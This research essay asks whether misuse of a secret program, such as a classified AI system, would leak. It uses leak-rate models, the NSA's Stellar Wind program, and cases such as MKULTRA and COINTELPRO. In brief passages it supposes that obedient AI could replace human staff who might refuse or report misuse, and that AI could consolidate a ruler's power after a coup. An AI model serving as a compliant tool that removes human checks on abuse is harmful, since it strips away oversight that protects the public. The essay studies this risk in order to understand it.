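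The estimates of *p* are much weaker than the general point. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. Grimes overcounted on purpose to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, and he notes that only people with adequate knowledge should count. This was reasonable when he was arguing against a moon-landing hoax that would have needed 411,000 people. However, *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) shows that it makes the rate nearly useless for small groups. At that rate, a conspiracy of 100 people would have only about a 4% chance of exposure in a century.

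The estimate is also biased in the other direction, because all three cases are secrets that came out. Including secrets that people kept would lower the estimate, but nobody can count them. Grimes accepts that this might make *p* too high but thinks his cautious assumptions more than compensate. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is unconvinced and argues that some types of conspiracy probably do not tend to fail.

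A reader's comment, nmrqip (2016), *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, also pointed out that the equations were wrong for groups whose size changes over time. In some of the graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the years passed, which the commenter compared to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) changed those equations but not the results for groups of constant size. Another reader objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three values when one was more than 50 times the others. The article's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

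If 200 people knew about the misuse of an AI program for 10 years, the chance of exposure would be 0.8% at the lowest of these rates and 38% at the highest. This evidence falls well short of showing whether such a secret would leak.

Still, the cases suggest that an *r* of 5% may be too high, at least for leaks to the public. At 5%, only 14 people need to understand the misuse before it is more likely than not that one of them will act. Far more than 14 people must have known about PRISM, yet it stayed secret for about six years. In the FBI case, 28 analysts worked on the hair comparisons that formed part of the scandal. If only they knew, and the chance of exposure was 50%, *r* would be about 2.4%. The problems went well beyond hair analysis, so more people probably knew and *r* was probably lower.

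But *r* also includes refusals and internal complaints, which Grimes's model leaves out. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed the FBI laboratory, wrote several hundred letters about it to his superiors between 1992 and 1997. They ignored him, and the public learned of the problems in 1998, years after his letters first counted as action under the formula. A high *P* therefore means only that a misuser will probably meet some resistance. Someone who controls the program may be able to replace a person who refuses or suppress a complaint.

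### What criminals give up for secrecy

Criminal gangs also want their members to know little, but this makes it harder for members to work together. In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) built an economic model of the problem. Criminals can't sue an accomplice who breaks a promise, so they need some other hold over each other. Suppose Ann gives Bob incriminating information about herself. Bob can punish her if she stops cooperating, which makes her more reliable. But if the police catch Bob, they will catch Ann too.

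How much members should share depends on how likely the police are to catch each of them. If everyone's risk is similar, the best arrangement is either to share nothing or to form pairs, in which each person has information only about their partner. If the risks differ a lot, it is better for the members in most danger to give their information to one or two people whom the police are unlikely to catch. This could explain why some terrorist groups use small cells while the Mafia had powerful leaders who stayed away from the crimes.

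An earlier version of the paper, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), *How to Organize Crime*, illustrates this with a gang of four people. Two members each have a 25% chance of being caught on their own, and the other two each have a higher chance, *β*. The gang gains 1 when a member shares information and loses 2 when the police catch a member.

- If Carl gives his information to Dana, the gang loses him whenever the police catch Dana but would not otherwise have caught Carl. The expected cost is 2*β*(1 − *β*).
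- If Carl gives it to Alice, who already shares information with Bob, the police will find him if they catch either of them. The chance of that is 7/16, so the expected cost is 2 × 7/16 × (1 − *β*).

Pairing Carl with Dana is therefore cheaper when *β* is below 7/16, or about 44%. Above that, Carl and Dana should both rely on the safer pair.

An official who misuses a classified program can avoid most of this trade-off. The staff don't need incriminating information about each other, because they can already lose their clearances or go to prison for talking. They also don't need to be willing criminals, since most believe their work is lawful, whereas everyone in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model knows the organization is criminal. A gang that told its members as little as a classified program tells its staff would struggle to keep them cooperating, but the program can rely on salaries, patriotism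 and the law.

The model also assumes that there are police. They can sometimes do better by ignoring one gang member and dividing their attention equally among the rest, because the gang then shifts from pairs to a less efficient hierarchy around the ignored member. Such tactics can't work if nobody outside a secret program is investigating it, or if the investigators report to the person misusing it.

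The trade-off still applies to the few who know about the misuse. They need to trust each other, and any of them could expose the others by confessing. If obedient AI did their work, the misuser would avoid that risk. Forethought warns that after a coup, a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI.

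## What happened when few officials could see the NSA surveillance program begun in 2001?

The President's Surveillance Program, code-named Stellar Wind, is one of the few secret programs with a public count of how many people knew about it. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect international communications and phone and internet records without court orders. President George W. Bush authorized it on October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, and it ran until early 2007. The NSA cleared more than 3,000 people for the program. But for the first year and a half, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access, and one of them wrote all of the department's opinions on its legality.

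The inspectors general of five agencies investigated the program and published a short report in July 2009, but the full version stayed classified. Two longer documents contain most of the detail. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009) became public in June 2013, when the Guardian published a copy leaked by Edward Snowden. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009) came out with redactions in April 2015, after the New York Times sued for the full report.

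### What the NSA collected

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it intercepts communications on a wire inside the United States. Bush's authorization bypassed that court for four kinds of data:

- the content of phone calls
- the content of emails and other internet messages
- phone metadata, such as who called whom, when and for how long
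- internet metadata, such as the sender and recipient of an email

To collect content, the NSA needed probable cause to believe that one party to a communication was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism. The NSA Office of the Inspector General counted about 37,664 phone numbers and email addresses that the agency targeted for content collection. About 3,000 of these (8%) belonged to targets in the United States.

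The NSA collected metadata in bulk. Two phone companies gave it records of every call on their long-distance and international networks. Analysts typically traced a suspect's contacts and then those contacts' contacts.

The NSA had reason to expect legal problems with the 2001 program. In 1999 it had proposed a milder one, which would have traced contacts through American phone numbers while keeping the numbers hidden even from its analysts. The Justice Department office that handled FISA cases replied that this would count as electronic surveillance under the act and was not permissible. The head of that office did not learn of the 2001 program until three months after it began.

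### Who controlled the access list

David Addington, Vice President Cheney's lawyer, drafted the authorization. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, advised him on the technology, but no other NSA employee took part, and Hayden recalled no Justice Department lawyers at the meetings he attended. The first version was broad enough to cover calls between two people in the United States. Hayden did not realize this until Addington pointed it out. He then told Addington that the NSA would not collect such calls, and Addington narrowed the next version.

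The NSA could admit the operational staff it needed from the FBI, the CIA and its own ranks. Hayden had to ask the White House to admit anyone else, including members of Congress, judges and the NSA's inspector general. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House Counsel, told investigators that Bush personally decided each of these requests, including those for Justice Department officials.

The list had about 90 NSA employees after a week, more than 190 people in all after 30 days and more than 500 by June 2002. By January 2007 the total was 3,033.

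| Institution | People cleared by January 2007 |
|---|---|
| NSA | 1,936 |
| FBI | 467 |
| CIA | 460 |
| Justice Department, outside the FBI | 64 |
| Congress | 60 |
| FISA court | 14 |
| White House | 14 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 13 |
| Defense Department, outside the NSA | 5 |

About 94% of these people worked for the three agencies that ran the program or used its results. Until May 2005, a basic clearance covered only the fact that the program existed, and people needed a second level of access to see whom it targeted.

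To recognize misuse, insiders need to know what a program does, to whom, and under what legal authority. Many of the NSA's analysts knew the first two but little about the third. Hayden kept the authorization in his safe, and most of the operational staff could not read it, nor could the official who approved targets for content collection. Hayden told the first group of staff that the President had authorized the program and that the NSA's general counsel had found it legal. After that, the agency's lawyers answered questions as they came up.

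This arrangement caused mistakes even among people trying to obey the rules. The NSA Office of the Inspector General found that limited access to the authorization, which the staff involved were not allowed to read, was a primary cause of two early violations of it.

### One lawyer's opinions

Attorney General John Ashcroft learned of the program on October 4, 2001, and approved the authorization "as to form and legality" the same day. Daniel Levin, one of his advisers, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that Ashcroft said someone had pushed the document in front of him and told him to sign it. Levin was not in the room, and neither Ashcroft nor Addington gave the investigators an interview.

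The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, had not written an opinion on the program when the NSA started work. John Yoo, a deputy there, had written two memos about a "hypothetical" surveillance program. He completed his first opinion on the actual one on November 2, 2001, almost four weeks after the work began.

Yoo acknowledged that the authorization was "in tension with FISA", but argued that Congress could not constitutionally stop the President from conducting warrantless searches to protect national security. He therefore thought courts should read FISA as leaving that power alone unless Congress had clearly said otherwise, which in his view it had not.

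He warned in the opinion that it had not gone through his office's usual editing and review, because the subject was so sensitive and time was short. He included nearly the same warning in another opinion in October 2002, but gave only the sensitivity and the classification as reasons.

Jay Bybee, who ran the Office of Legal Counsel for most of this period, could not have reviewed the opinions because he was never given access to the program. He told investigators that he had not known Yoo was working alone on a compartmented program and that he learned of it from the press. Ashcroft asked the White House to give access to his deputy, Larry Thompson, and his chief of staff, David Ayres, but neither received it. Gonzales recalled that Ashcroft had called this "inconvenient," but Gonzales said he never had the impression that it made the department's advice worse.

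### What the NSA's lawyers and inspector general could see

The NSA's general counsel took a day to conclude that the authorization was legal. Two of his colleagues agreed a week after the program began. None of them formally recorded their reasons. When the general counsel asked to see Yoo's opinion, Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line.

The NSA's inspector general did not get access to the program until August 2002, ten months after it began. According to the general counsel, the President would not allow it sooner. Hayden did not remember the exact reason, but thought that giving the inspector general access had seemed inappropriate while the program was new and possibly temporary. The inspector general, who had taken office only that April, suggested that officials may have been reluctant to give access to a new or acting inspector general.

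Once he had access, he changed several things within months:

- He got the officials who ran the program to hold monthly meetings about its problems.
- He recommended that Hayden give key staff written instructions on what they were allowed to do. Addington still refused to show them the authorization, so from March 2003 Hayden sent letters explaining it.
- He learned that the NSA had not reported some violations to its usual overseers because none of them had the clearance to read about them. He advised Hayden to report them to the President.

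The last of these was only a partial remedy, because the reports went to the President's lawyer at the White House, which had set up the program.

In December 2003 the NSA's inspector general and deputy general counsel met a Justice Department official and asked to see Yoo's opinion. Addington turned up unexpectedly and refused again. The inspector general, the general counsel and his deputy all said they could do their jobs without it, although the inspector general found it "strange that NSA was told to execute a secret program" on a legal theory it could not see. So the people who knew the technology could not check the legal argument, and Yoo's colleagues, who could have checked it, did not know it existed.

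### What Philbin and Goldsmith found

Yoo left the department in May 2003, and Patrick Philbin, another deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, took over the work. Jack Goldsmith became head of the office that October. Goldsmith later said that the White House had wanted Yoo for the post but Ashcroft had objected. Unlike Bybee, Goldsmith was given access to the program.

The two men found serious problems with Yoo's opinions. Yoo had not discussed a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress did mean the act to apply in wartime. He had also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep up production during the Korean War. In a famous concurring opinion, Justice Jackson wrote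 that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

An ordinary review by a colleague would very likely have caught both omissions in 2001, because spotting them required no secret knowledge. The wartime section is in the published statute, and American law students generally read *Youngstown* in their first constitutional law course.

The third problem was harder to find because doing so required both the legal opinions and the technical facts. Yoo's early memos had described a program that differed in important ways from what the NSA was doing. Between March 6 and 8, 2004, the department concluded that his opinions, which the White House had relied on for more than two years, did not cover the program at all.

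Philbin and Goldsmith were both Bush appointees, and neither had joined as a critic. Bybee had hired Philbin for the same rank as Yoo. Both men wanted to keep most of the program, and they relied more on a different argument, that Congress had approved such surveillance when it authorized military force after September 11. That argument let them defend three of the four kinds of collection, but they concluded that FISA and the federal wiretap law prohibited the fourth, the bulk collection of internet metadata.

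### The confrontation of March 2004

The authorization was due to expire on March 11, and the President wanted the Attorney General to approve its renewal. James Comey had succeeded Thompson as Ashcroft's deputy, and the White House had let him into the program. The dispute then moved quickly:

- **March 4:** Comey told Ashcroft about the legal problems. Ashcroft fell seriously ill later that day, and Comey took over his duties.
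- **March 9:** The White House tried to persuade the department and the FBI to support the whole program, but Comey would not approve it.
- **March 10:** Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his approval. As Comey later told the Senate, Ashcroft refused and said that Comey was now in charge.
- **March 11:** Bush renewed the program anyway. Gonzales approved it as to form and legality in place of the Attorney General.
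- **March 12:** Comey and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, met Bush. Both had been ready to resign, along with other senior officials.
- **March 19:** Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk and gave the NSA a week to stop.

Mueller's notes from the night of March 10 cast doubt on Gonzales's claim that the access limits had merely been inconvenient. According to the notes, Ashcroft said that the White House's strict compartmentalization had kept him from getting the advice he needed.

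In this case, who had access mattered more than how many people did. Hundreds of people at the NSA, CIA and FBI knew of the program by mid-2002, but they had not forced a legal review. A few senior Justice Department officials forced one within a year of Yoo's departure, because they could read the opinions and the President wanted their department's approval. If Bybee and Thompson had been given access in 2001, the review might have come much sooner, though they might also have agreed with Yoo.

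Access to the program did not let the Justice Department block it. Hayden continued it without the Attorney General's approval. He later explained that the congressional leaders he had briefed on March 10 supported the program, that he knew its value and that his own lawyers considered it legal. Bush relented only when he faced resignations that the public would have noticed. He wrote in his memoir that the prospect reminded him of the resignations that damaged President Nixon during Watergate.

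The victory was also limited. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk on March 26, but on July 14 the FISA court issued an order that gave the agency essentially the same authority. The order limited how many people could see the data and which links the NSA could collect from, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General later described violations of it. The dispute brought in a court that could set conditions and look for breaches, but most of the surveillance continued.

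### Why did so few people object?

If everyone on the list in June 2002 had recognized misuse and 5% had been willing to refuse or report it, about 25 people would have objected. The NSA Office of the Inspector General mentions no employee who refused to take part. But William Binney, a senior NSA mathematician, retired at the end of October 2001 and later said he left because of the program. Thousands of people eventually knew about it, but very few are known to have resisted.

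One explanation is that people who recognize misuse usually keep quiet. Another is that most of the staff did not think they were seeing misuse. They saw a program against terrorists, weeks or months after the September 11 attacks, and their director told them that lawyers had approved it. The record does not show how much each factor contributed. If the first explanation is mainly right, giving more staff access to the legal opinions would not have helped much.

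Members of Congress who were briefed could do little with what they knew. Hayden first briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees on October 25, 2001, and later said that nobody told him to stop in the dozens of briefings that followed. But Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Cheney in July 2003 that he could not fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it, because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer.

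Until January 2006, the NSA had briefed only two FISA court judges, one after the other, and one law clerk on the program. The second judge could read a short legal memo but not keep it. The government never brought the two judges a case about the program itself, so they did not rule on whether it was legal.

Lawyers at private companies resisted more than the government's own staff did. The NSA approached seven companies, and three agreed within days. Of the other four, one gave minimal help, two eventually refused, one of them over legal liability, and the NSA dropped the last when that company's general counsel wanted to ask an outside lawyer. In 2003, one of the three main partners demanded and received written assurance from the Attorney General.

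Lawyers at the companies that refused to take part knew much less about the program than the NSA's lawyers did, but customers could sue their employers. The refusals had little effect, because the NSA could reach about 81% of international calls through its three main partners. None of the companies that refused told the public.

### How the public learned

Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in the Justice Department office that prepared FISA applications, had a high-level clearance but no access to the program. He noticed that certain applications went only to the court's chief judge, outside the normal process. According to a 2008 Newsweek article, a supervisor told him she assumed that whatever was behind this was illegal. In 2004 he called The New York Times from a pay phone in a subway station.

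Tamm could see the anomaly only because of the steps officials had taken to protect the secret. The head of his office, who had access to the program, had set up special procedures for applications that might contain information from it, since most of the court's judges did not know it existed. Lawyers without access still had to work around what they were not told. When secrecy disrupts people's normal work, it is harder to hide from them that a program exists than to hide what it does.

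Tamm knew too little to describe the program, so the reporters, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, had to piece it together from nearly a dozen current and former officials. The newspaper held the story for about a year after the White House argued that publishing it would harm national security. It appeared on December 16, 2005, more than four years after the program began, and Bush confirmed part of it the next day. The FBI searched Tamm's home in 2007, but the government never charged him.

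Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, saw a different part of the system. In 2003 he found that equipment in his building was copying internet traffic and sending it to a room that ordinary employees could not enter. After the Times story appeared, he gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, documents showing how the cables were connected, and the group used them in a lawsuit against AT&T. He could show that the equipment copied a great deal of traffic, but not what the NSA kept or read, and the government never officially confirmed what the room was for. Congress gave the phone companies retroactive immunity in 2008, which ended the case.

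Neither man had all three facts. Tamm saw odd paperwork and Klein saw cables, and each understood enough to suspect that the NSA or the Justice Department was avoiding normal legal controls. This suggests that people outside a compartment can help expose what happens inside it. But Tamm and Klein needed journalists or lawyers who could compare their evidence with other people's, and that took years.

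Publicity changed the program's legal basis further. In January 2006 the NSA briefed the rest of the FISA court's judges. One phone company became unwilling to supply metadata without a court order, and the court issued one in May. By January 2007 it had approved versions of the remaining collection, and the last presidential authorization expired on February 1.

### The case for the program and its secrecy

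Hayden always maintained that the program was lawful, and he argued that getting orders under FISA took too long. The NSA said it waited an average of four to six weeks between requesting an ordinary FISA order and receiving data, and a terrorist might have changed phones by then. Even emergency orders took a day or more. Congress could have amended FISA, but some officials apparently feared that a public debate would reveal how the NSA collected intelligence.

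Experience with court orders partly supports this argument. When the court took over the collection of foreign targets' communications in January 2007, the number of phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000, partly because of the paperwork. Congress loosened the law that August and again in 2008. In effect, it decided that the old rules were too slow for much of this work, though it did not endorse Bush's claim that he could ignore them.

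The need for speed is a much weaker argument for keeping the legal opinions from people inside the government. The NSA already knew its own methods, so withholding Yoo's reasoning from its general counsel could not have protected those methods. The deputy general counsel understood that the opinion was withheld because it was confidential legal advice to the President. Outside the government, the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) argued that the inspectors' criticism of the opinions strengthened the Archive's case for publishing them.

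According to the New York Times's summary of the full report, quoted by Lawfare, secrecy also made the program less effective, and many intelligence officials struggled to name specific terrorist attacks it had stopped. The program may still have been useful, since it could have helped investigators without stopping an attack by itself.

The courts never settled whether the program was legal. One federal judge ruled against it in 2006 and another in 2010, but appeals courts overturned both decisions on other grounds. They overturned the first because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had spied on them, and the second because the law did not allow the plaintiffs in that case to sue the government for damages.

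## How did other secret abuses come to light?

The NSA program of 2001 is only one case. Comparing it with six earlier abuses helps to show whether secrecy usually keeps people from recognizing wrongdoing. Five were secret government programs:

- **Operation CHAOS**, in which the CIA built up files on American antiwar and civil rights activists
- **MKULTRA**, the CIA's research on drugs and other ways to control behavior, which included drugging people without their knowledge
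- **CIA mail opening**, mainly of letters between the United States and the Soviet Union
- **COINTELPRO**, the FBI's campaign to disrupt political groups inside the United States
- **Biopreparat**, a Soviet organization that developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise

The sixth case, the Tuskegee syphilis study, was never secret. US health officials published its results for decades while they left sick men untreated. It is therefore a rough control, showing how long an abuse can last even when anyone can read about it.

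| Case | How access was limited | Who knew | First known recognition | How the public learned | Years from start to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAOS, 1967–74 | Sealed unit within an already secretive CIA staff | 52 staff; more than 600 people briefed | CIA officers, by 1969 | Newspaper report, December 1974 | 7 |
| MKULTRA, 1953–73 | Two officers knew everything and wrote little down | 2 in full; dozens or hundreds in part* | CIA inspectors, by 1963 at the latest | Presidential commission, June 1975 | 22 |
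| Mail opening, 1953–73 | CIA told the Post Office it was only copying envelopes | Dozens at least* | Participants, from early on | Press reports, 1974–75 | About 22 |
| COINTELPRO, 1956–71 | FBI kept it within the bureau | Hundreds at least* | Unknown | Burglary, March 1971 | 15 |
| Biopreparat, about 1973–92 | Civilian front and cover stories for staff | About 30,000 employees*, many of whom did not know its purpose | Unknown | Defector told Britain in 1989; Russia admitted the weapons program in 1992 | 16* to Britain, 19* to the public |
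| Tuskegee, 1932–72 | No limits | Thousands of doctors could have known* | Outside doctors, by 1965 at the latest | Newspaper report, July 1972 | 40 |

Asterisks mark estimates. Investigators counted the people briefed on CHAOS, but there is no comparable count for the other programs.

### CHAOS was isolated, but hundreds knew of it

In 1967 President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the antiwar protests and urban riots. The CIA set up a small group that August to find out, although the law barred the agency from internal security work. The fullest account is *Special Operations Group*, a chapter in the June 1975 report of the Rockefeller Commission, a presidential commission on the CIA's activities inside the United States. The group repeatedly found no significant foreign connection, but the White House kept telling the CIA to look harder. By the end, the group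 had files on about 7,200 US citizens and a computer index of some 300,000 names.

The group was one of the most isolated units in the CIA. It worked in a basement vault and received its cables through a channel that nobody else could read. Its staff split the computer index into streams with separate passwords. According to a 1969 CIA memorandum, Richard Helms, the agency's director, told the group's chief to hide part of its work even from his nominal boss, the head of counterintelligence. The operation had no annual review, and there is no sign that anyone asked the CIA's general counsel whether it was legal. In November 1972 the group's secrecy kept the inspector general's staff from seeing its files during a field survey.

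CIA witnesses gave two reasons for this secrecy. The group wanted to protect the privacy of the Americans in its files, and it worried that colleagues who learned only fragments would misunderstand the operation. Both reasons are plausible, and people running an honest program might give the same ones. But the secrecy also kept out the people most likely to notice that the files had little to do with foreign influence.

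The Rockefeller Commission concluded that isolation let the operation exceed the CIA's authority without senior officials' knowledge, and that regular review could have corrected this in time. Its evidence only partly supports the first conclusion, because Helms knew about the general problem, if not every instance of it. He testified that he did not know the group had used three agents to report on domestic activists. But in February 1969 he sent Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, a CIA study of student protest and warned in an accompanying letter that its section on American students was outside the agency's charter.

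Many of his subordinates knew too. By September 1969 there was enough dissent that Helms sent the heads of the CIA's directorates a memorandum defending the operation. One division wanted "nothing to do" with it and supplied a single lead to a possible agent. Some of the resistance came from regional chiefs who disliked handing over their sources. But in 1971 a group of 14 middle managers wrote two memoranda questioning whether the operation was proper. Only one of them had been briefed on it, but several others had picked up enough to agree. The operation continued until March 1974.

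### Only two people knew all of MKULTRA

MKULTRA comes closer to what critics fear in a classified AI program. Allen Dulles, then the CIA's director, approved it in April 1953 and exempted it from the agency's usual contracts and audits. When the inspector general examined it ten years later, his office typed only one copy of its findings. According to the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963), only two people in the division that ran the program fully understood it. They had recorded little of what they knew and applied need-to-know strictly, even to close colleagues and clerical staff.

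The CIA paid scientists at universities and hospitals through supposed research foundations, so the scientists' employers did not know where the money came from. The leading scientists knew they were working for the CIA but typically did not know about parallel research by others. In 1977, CIA director Stansfield Turner told the Senate that surviving records named 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions. Many of these researchers could not have described the program as a whole.

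The worst part of the program was easier to recognize. From 1955, agents of the Bureau of Narcotics, a federal drug enforcement agency, gave CIA drugs to people who did not know they were in an experiment. Some of the victims were ill for hours or days, and at least one went to the hospital. The agents could not follow up properly because they had to hide what they had done. They were not scientists, but they knew that they were secretly drugging people and that it was for the CIA. Compartmentalization could not have hidden the drugging from the agents who did it.

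Other staff knew enough about the drugs to object to them. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who had guided MKULTRA from the start, reported in 1960 that some CIA officers refused to use its drugs in operations on basic moral grounds. These refusals did not end the testing, and officers could refuse to use the drugs without knowing how Gottlieb's division had tested them.

The inspectors recognized the problem. According to a later CIA memorandum, an inspector general's survey had already described the drug research in 1957. In 1963, the inspector general recommended that the agency stop testing on unwitting people in the United States. He acknowledged that the tests put citizens' rights and interests at risk, but the deciding argument was the damage to the CIA if the tests became known. He added that testing on foreigners could continue. *MKULTRA* (1963), an internal CIA memorandum, records that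 Gottlieb disputed three of the ten recommendations, including the one on unwitting subjects.

The CIA suspended the covert tests after the inspection, though it kept the apartments it had used for them until the mid-1960s and continued a smaller version of the program into the early 1970s. The inspection probably protected some people, but it did not lead the agency to tell the victims, Congress or the public. An appendix to the 1977 Senate hearing, reproduced by the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, found no evidence that anyone had ever informed Congress of the testing programs. It also attributes the programs' strict compartmentalization partly to fear of the consequences if people learned that the agency was doing "unethical and illicit" things.

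### Officials who opened mail knew it was illegal

The CIA's mail project in New York began in February 1953 by copying addresses, but within a few years officers were opening the letters. The main account is *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), from the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate. Over 20 years, officers photographed the outside of about 2.7 million letters and opened 215,820, usually with a kettle and a narrow stick. Only postal workers looking for an address, or someone with a warrant, could lawfully open first-class mail.

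The people who might have stopped the project knew the least about it. In 1952 the CIA told the Post Office that it only wanted to examine the envelopes. Henry Montague, the postal inspector in charge in New York, recalled telling the CIA's officers not to open anything, and said they agreed. The officers later slipped letters into their pockets or an attaché case, opened them elsewhere and returned them the next day. The postal clerk who brought them the mail got a $500 bonus each year, but the CIA never told him that the officers were opening it.

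The secrecy extended to the CIA's own leaders. Two directors, John McCone and William Raborn, apparently never learned of the project. Mid-level officers asked some senior officials to approve copying envelopes when the officers already planned to open the letters. Unlike the director in the invented threat-ranking program, who knew everything while the staff knew only fragments, these directors knew less than some of their staff. Compartments therefore hid the abuse from people with the power to end it.

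Most of the major participants believed they were breaking the law, which was a primary reason they kept the project from other officials. Howard Osborn, the CIA's director of security from 1964 to 1974, told the Church Committee that he had known throughout that the project was illegal. The FBI found out about it in 1958 while looking into a mail program of its own. It asked for copies rather than objecting, and eventually received more than 57,000.

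The CIA's inspectors reviewed the project in 1961 and 1969. They complained that nobody was in charge of all of it, that nobody knew its cost and that it produced little useful intelligence. The criticisms were strong but mostly about management. When the inspector general discussed the second review with Helms, the director "listened intently, as I recall, and that was it." The project ran for almost four more years.

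William Cotter was in an especially good position to stop the mail opening. He had worked for the CIA, knew about the project, and became the Post Office's chief inspector in 1969. The Church Committee found that his CIA secrecy agreement and his loyalty to the agency kept him from telling the Postmaster General for several years. His growing concern eventually helped persuade Osborn to recommend ending the project, and the CIA ended it in February 1973 because the project had become a political risk. A secrecy agreement can therefore keep people quiet long after they have recognized an abuse, even after they have left the agency.

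### Outsiders exposed COINTELPRO and Biopreparat

Agents working on COINTELPRO could recognize the abuse even more easily. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* lists FBI actions meant to break up marriages, get people fired and set violent groups against each other, as well as a long effort to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. An agent who drafted an anonymous letter to ruin a marriage did not need information from another compartment to see that this was wrong. FBI offices across the country took part for 15 years, but no serving agent is known to have told the public.

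Burglars exposed the FBI's abuses instead. On the night of March 8, 1971, while much of the country followed the Ali-Frazier boxing match, activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. They took more than 1,000 documents and mailed copies to newspapers. The FBI never caught them. Kimberley, in *Freedom Rider*, counts eight people in the group, while HeinOnline's *COINTELPRO* (2026) mentions four who broke in. Both may be right, since some members stayed outside.

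The documents brought the abuses to light only with a good deal of outside help. Kimberley notes that most of the media refused to cover the story, though The Washington Post published it. One of the documents had the word "COINTELPRO" on it with no explanation. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, asked the government what it meant and sued when officials refused to say. He received the first documents on the program itself in December 1973. The FBI had formally ended the program in April 1971, within weeks of the burglary.

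Biopreparat was far larger and arguably had more to hide. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and Biopreparat worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox under the cover of civilian medicine. Former employees later described several cover stories. New staff might hear that they were protecting the public from disease, and more trusted staff that they were preparing defenses against an American attack. Only some learned that the aim was to make weapons. A microbiologist who grew bacteria in bulk could believe either story, because vaccine makers do the same.

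In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which gave the outside world a chance to find out about the wider weapons effort. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and outsiders could not investigate on site until 1992.

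The clearest evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and told British intelligence about Biopreparat. The public heard little until 1992, when Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons program had existed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States the same year. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a similar program until he inspected their old facilities in December 1991 and found none. If he was sincere, even a senior official who knew nearly everything about his own program could misjudge it because he was wrong about the American one.

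### Tuskegee continued without any secrecy

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began tracking several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Officials told the men they had "bad blood" and let them think they were getting treatment. Penicillin became the standard cure in the late 1940s, but officials withheld it to see how the disease progressed.

The doctors running the Tuskegee syphilis study published articles about it that other doctors could read. The first, in 1936, had "untreated syphilis" in its title, and about a dozen more followed. Readers could see what the doctors were doing and to whom. They could less easily see that the men had never agreed to it, because the articles did not explain how thoroughly the doctors had misled them. Even so, a physician reading in the 1950s knew that penicillin existed and that these men were not getting it.

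In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a young heart specialist in Detroit, wrote to one of the researchers on the Tuskegee syphilis study that he was astounded doctors would leave patients untreated, but nobody answered him. Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, heard colleagues talk about the study, asked for the documents, and received them. He filed an internal complaint in 1966. A panel of doctors met in 1969 to consider the criticism and decided to continue the study. Buxtun then took the story to the Associated Press, which published it in July 1972, and the government ended the study that November.

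Lack of information cannot explain most of those 40 years. Many white doctors did not think poor Black men had the same right to treatment as other patients, and each new article made the study look more like ordinary research. NASA's engineers got used to damaged boosters in a similar way. The same causes may explain some of the delay when an abuse in a secret program lasts for decades.

### Who recognized the abuses, and who exposed them

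Recognizing an abuse, stopping it and telling the public were usually the work of different people. The routes to discovery fall into six kinds:

- **Insiders with a full view.** Nobody who knew the whole of one of the four American secret programs is known to have exposed it to the public while it was running. Cotter knew enough about the mail project but kept quiet.
- **Workers at the edge.** Buxtun had no part in the Tuskegee study, and most of the managers who questioned CHAOS had not been briefed on it. They had less invested in the programs than the people who ran them.
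- **Newcomers.** James Schlesinger took over the CIA in early 1973 and soon learned, to his surprise, that it had been involved in a break-in at the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Ellsberg had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War. Schlesinger ordered all employees to report anything they thought violated the agency's charter.
- **Internal inspectors.** They examined MKULTRA and the mail project at least twice each, but could not see the CHAOS files in 1972.
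- **Defectors.** Pasechnik was beyond the reach of Soviet punishment by the time he talked.
- **Outsiders who took documents.** The Media burglars did not know about COINTELPRO before they broke in.

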